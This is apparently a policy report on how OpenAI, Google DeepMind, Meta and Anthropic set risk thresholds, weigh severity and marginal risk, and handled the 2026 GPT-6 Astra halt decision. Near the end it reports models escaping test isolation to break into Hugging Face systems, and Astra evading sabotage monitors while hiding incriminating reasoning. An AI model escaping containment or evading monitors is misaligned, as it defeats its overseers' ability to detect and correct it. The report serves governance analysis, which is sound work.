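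Some experts say that the risk is too high without giving a probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their answer is closer than any probability to a judgement about what is tolerable, though a respondent might also want a slowdown because of jobs or misinformation.

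### Numerical limits or capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues make a good case for numerical risk limits. A company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide after a test that the risk it found is acceptable. Numbers also put different dangers in the same units. Without them, a company might unknowingly accept a hundred times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons, because a list of abilities wouldn't show the difference.

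Their main argument against relying on numbers is that AI has little accident data and that rare, extreme events are the hardest to estimate. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so nobody can easily adjust the total. Regulators could check the results, but would need a lot of expertise.

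For these reasons, they wanted companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, with risk estimates as an additional input. That advice assumed that companies could measure capabilities much more reliably than risks. The gap has since narrowed, but only because some capability tests have become less reliable, as Anthropic and OpenAI have found. This doesn't make risk estimates any more reliable, because they use the same tests as inputs.

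Safety cases also need a limit, because somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* points out that government agencies commonly make this decision in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice, since the decision requires weighing possible harms against benefits such as scientific advances.

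Companies could undermine a limit by measuring only marginal risk, the risk that their model adds to what other available models already pose. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope when a developer releases model weights, which it can't take back. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow about tenfold over 24 releases without any release breaking the rule. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but the companies would then have to agree on how to divide it among themselves.

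A government could set usable limits by copying the structure of the aviation rules but not their precision. It could set a rough limit for mass casualties, a much stricter one for global catastrophes and the strictest for unrecoverable outcomes, whether or not anyone dies. Each limit would have to be loose enough for analysts to tell whether a risk exceeded it. If the limit for extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, AI development could have continued under the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament, but not under the median AI expert's estimate of 3 per cent, which comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year.

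## How does severity change training and release decisions?

None of the four companies gives a number for the probability of catastrophe it will accept, so severity can affect their decisions only through the duties attached to each capability level. Those duties get stricter as models become more capable, but they hardly change with how many people a failure could kill or whether anyone could repair the damage. The strictest duty, OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level, had its first real test in August 2026.

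### What each level requires

| Level | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Secure the model during development, and have adequate safeguards before deploying it |
| OpenAI, Critical | Have adequate safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified them |
| Google, critical capability level | Make a safety case before general release |
| Meta, moderate or lower | Nothing specific to the catastrophic threats it lists |
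| Meta, high | Tighten access to the weights, and deploy only once safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Meta, critical | The same, and continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, no levels | Publish regular risk reports, and delay a model only in certain competitive situations |

OpenAI can end its halt and resume development once it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, a step the 2025 framework left for later. A separate rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while development continues. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, company leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. The group considers the harm described for each threat, but no rule requires it to demand more protection against a worse one. The forum post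 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that even for High it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Google DeepMind (2025) states the principle of proportionality most plainly, describing its framework as designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". The framework does this at the lower end by separating significant from severe harm. Within severe harm, it requires a safety case both for a model that could help kill 5,000 people and for one that could help kill 50 million. Google's managers might expect a stronger case for the second model, but the framework doesn't specify how much stronger.

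At its critical level, Meta has a looser rule for security but a stricter one for development. It will protect the weights of a critical model "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it doesn't apply to high models. Meta says the security a critical model needs is incompatible with active development, because larger teams have to work with the model. Work should therefore stop until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta's summary table refers only to "acceptable levels", which could be a weaker test.

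Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to manage them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but it now promises less. Since February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do but can't commit to alone. Broadly, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model if it has a significant lead over its competitors, or if competitors with similar models are also taking strong precautions. It makes no such promise in a close race against careless competitors, whether or not people could repair the damage from a disaster.

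Anthropic's risk reports could make up for some of this by showing how much risk the company is accepting. But the August 2026 report does not grade severity, and its verdict that catastrophic harm is "likely" to be mitigated is the same for reversible and irreversible threats. If "likely" means 90 per cent, there is a one-in-ten chance that the protections are inadequate, though the chance of catastrophe is lower because a model with inadequate protections may still do nothing harmful. A company might reasonably accept that much doubt about its protections against damage that its staff could repair next week, but not against damage that nobody could ever repair.

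### Marginal risk

A company's duties can also depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

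Meta's critical grade involves a similar comparison, because it can depend on whether a release would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a competitor's model already enables the same scenario, Meta's model presumably doesn't do so uniquely, and Meta would rate it high instead. Meta also compares each new model with similar ones from other companies when it assesses the remaining risk. Google considers other available models when it decides whether to release its own.

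The companies' argument runs roughly as follows:

- People who want to do harm will use the least protected model that is good enough.
- If such a model is already available, withholding another one prevents little harm.
- Withholding it also has costs, because defenders lose a useful tool.
- The careful company loses customers and influence to a careless one, which then sets the pace.

Judging a model by the risk it adds to that from existing models works well for many kinds of misuse. Suppose 20 criminal groups already have a model that gives each a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack. A second model that would give them the same chance, but refuses most of their requests, adds almost no risk because the groups will keep using the first one.

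The argument is weak when each model is a separate source of danger, as may be the case for loss of control. Suppose each developer's model has an independent 1 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity. The total risk is 1 per cent with one developer and 4.9 per cent with five. The fifth developer adds 0.96 percentage points, nearly as much as the first. A weapons manual, by contrast, adds little danger if a similar one is already available. The fifth model would add less if all five shared the same flaw, but a company would need evidence of a shared flaw before assuming this.

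An unrecoverable outcome can happen only once, which gives the companies' argument a little support. If competitors have a chance *q* of ending the world and a new model has an independent chance *p*, the new model adds *p*(1 − *q*) to the total risk. When *p* is 1 per cent, it adds 0.95 percentage points if *q* is 5 per cent, but only 0.1 if *q* is 90 per cent. A company could conclude that its own model hardly matters only if it believed that its competitors would almost certainly end the world. In that case, stopping them would be worth far more than anything the company could gain by joining them.

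The size of the harm also changes what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk under OpenAI's clause. An extra 0.1 percentage points of risk amounts to five expected deaths if an attack would kill 5,000 people, and 8.3 million if it would kill everybody. The clause uses the same word for both. The clause also assumes that the company can correct a mistake. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and fraud increased, it could tighten them again within days, but it could not undo an unrecoverable outcome.

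Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Suppose competitors pose a 5 per cent risk of an unrecoverable outcome, and a careful company would add an independent 1 per cent by continuing development. Continuing lowers the total risk only if the company's research and example cut the competitors' risk to about 4 per cent or less. The argument can therefore hold even when the outcome is extinction, but it requires the company to reduce other developers' risk by nearly as much as it adds. Nobody has measured such an effect, and the company has a commercial reason to believe in it.

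Companies can also use each other's models as the baseline. Two developers may each be willing to stop if the other does, but both will carry on if each treats the other's next model as inevitable. No company can fix this by improving its own framework. OpenAI accepts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing frontier development requires collective action by the leading developers, combined with government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another.

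### Acts and outcomes

A release can be impossible to undo even if the harm it causes is easy to repair, and the reverse is also possible.

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Harm people could repair | Harm they couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | No | Fraud that banks learn to block | A pandemic from a new virus that someone designed with the model |
| Offer access through the company's own servers | Yes, by withdrawing access | A power cut | The same pandemic, if the design was finished before the company withdrew access |
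| Use the model inside the company | Yes, by shutting it down | A break-in at another company | Sabotage that passes unnoticed into later models |

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible act, because anyone can copy the files and the developer cannot delete every copy. It also removes most of the safeguards of a hosted model, since the company can no longer monitor conversations, ban accounts or reserve the most dangerous abilities for trusted customers.

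The frameworks account for open weights mainly in their testing. OpenAI counts releasing the weights of an existing model as a significant change that may need a new review, and says its testers should retrain such a model as an attacker might. Meta requires safeguards to reduce the risk to a level suited to the form of release, and updates its published assessment when a closed model becomes open. Neither company sets a lower capability threshold for models with published weights.

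A lower threshold for open models would make sense because tests can miss abilities that emerge later. OpenAI treats any test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since users may find better ways to draw out what a model can do. Suppose a model scores just below High, and a year later new tools push it above. OpenAI could quickly add safeguards if it hosted the model, but it could not take back published weights. The lower thresholds that Raman and colleagues proposed would leave some room for such errors. Publishing the weights also permanently raises the baseline against which other companies measure marginal risk, so they may decide they need weaker safeguards.

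With hosted access, a company can learn from a model's release and still change its mind, an advantage that economists call quasi-option value. But withdrawing the model doesn't take back the answers it has already given. The option to withdraw therefore helps a lot when harm builds over months, but little when an attacker can copy a plan in an hour.

A model may do harm during internal use, before its developer decides whether to release it, so a rule that applies only at public release can come too late. In 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reported that Anthropic then found that its own models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations.

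The frameworks partly cover internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. Google extends safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research. Meta thinks loss of control may be about as likely with internal use as with other deployment. It plans to assess internal risks regularly and give the relevant authorities summaries as appropriate.

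### Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI had to apply its Critical rules.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
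| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on access to the weights, and monitoring of every use in which Astra could act as an agent. The company published it the day after reaching its preliminary conclusion. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

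The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 18 August, OpenAI linked the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, describes the pause as a response to the incident, which had not involved Astra. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, but the large run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August.

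By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more mixed results from an outside tester, the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it chose the more cautious classification.

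That classification didn't prevent a broad release. On 1 September OpenAI declined to say when it would release the general version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and it did so two days later. It first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers and planned to widen access to vetted defenders later. OpenAI justified the release by citing its own safeguards, not what competitors had done.

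### Was the halt rule followed?

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but stopped only part of it. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the rule took effect and what counts as specifying a safeguard.

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted further development on 7 August until it had specified a Critical standard. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and by that date the company couldn't rule out that Astra had already reached it. Some training and testing nevertheless continued.

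OpenAI can reasonably reply that it hadn't yet formally classified Astra as Critical, and that it had already specified stricter controls and paused the work that didn't meet them. When it made the classification on 1 September, it also declared the safeguards sufficient for release. On this reading, the rule never required a complete stop.

The reply fits the wording of the rule better, because development can resume as soon as the safeguards are specified. But the word "halt" guarantees little, because OpenAI decided when the model was Critical, wrote the new security requirements and judged whether it had met them. It described the controls publicly in general terms, but the framework contained no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check them.

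OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It missed that expectation, releasing Astra under the 2025 version while the rewrite was still in progress. Although an expectation is weaker than a promise, the update would have been the natural place to define the missing standard before the company needed it.

Such ambiguities can have legal consequences, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released an earlier coding model. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the claim. To enforce the halt rule, a regulator would first have to establish what it required.

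### What changed afterwards

OpenAI has since changed its practices more clearly than its written thresholds. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would apply at every capability level, so a company couldn't avoid it by deciding that a model was just below Critical. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to put the practices in writing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

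Severity played a limited part in the Astra decision. OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A $5 billion loss would fit the last scenario, although the *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at hundreds of billions. Disrupting critical infrastructure could do far more damage than that $5 billion loss. OpenAI's public account doesn't rank the scenarios by size or by how well people could recover.

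How well the safeguards would work depends partly on whether the damage can be reversed. OpenAI aims for its internal monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour may be fast enough to contain a stolen password, but not to stop damage that becomes permanent within minutes. For outside users, the system can pause or end many conversations automatically, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it does.

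Monitors may also miss sabotage. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes evaded the monitors, and it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating reasoning. OpenAI nevertheless considered Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In one test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, the predecessor tried in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI later added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Weaker monitoring of a model that behaves well in tests may be acceptable when staff can repair whatever goes wrong, but it is harder to accept when one undetected failure could be permanent.

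OpenAI's precautions in releasing Astra were sensible for most cyber risks. The company kept Astra on its own servers, limited the most dangerous abilities and reported the flaws it found to the people who could fix them. If it had misjudged the risk, it could have restricted access further while defenders repaired their systems.

Biology would be a harder test of the framework's halt rule, which is almost identical there even though the biology entry mentions millions of deaths and "few available societal safeguards". Astra reached only High in biology. OpenAI has begun preparing for Critical by developing four detailed scenarios and consulting 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, and it may decide on much stricter safeguards. But the written rule would still allow it to repeat the Astra timetable, with 27 days between the first warning and public release. Software companies can release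 a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but if someone used a model to design a new pathogen, withdrawing the model the next day would not recover the design.
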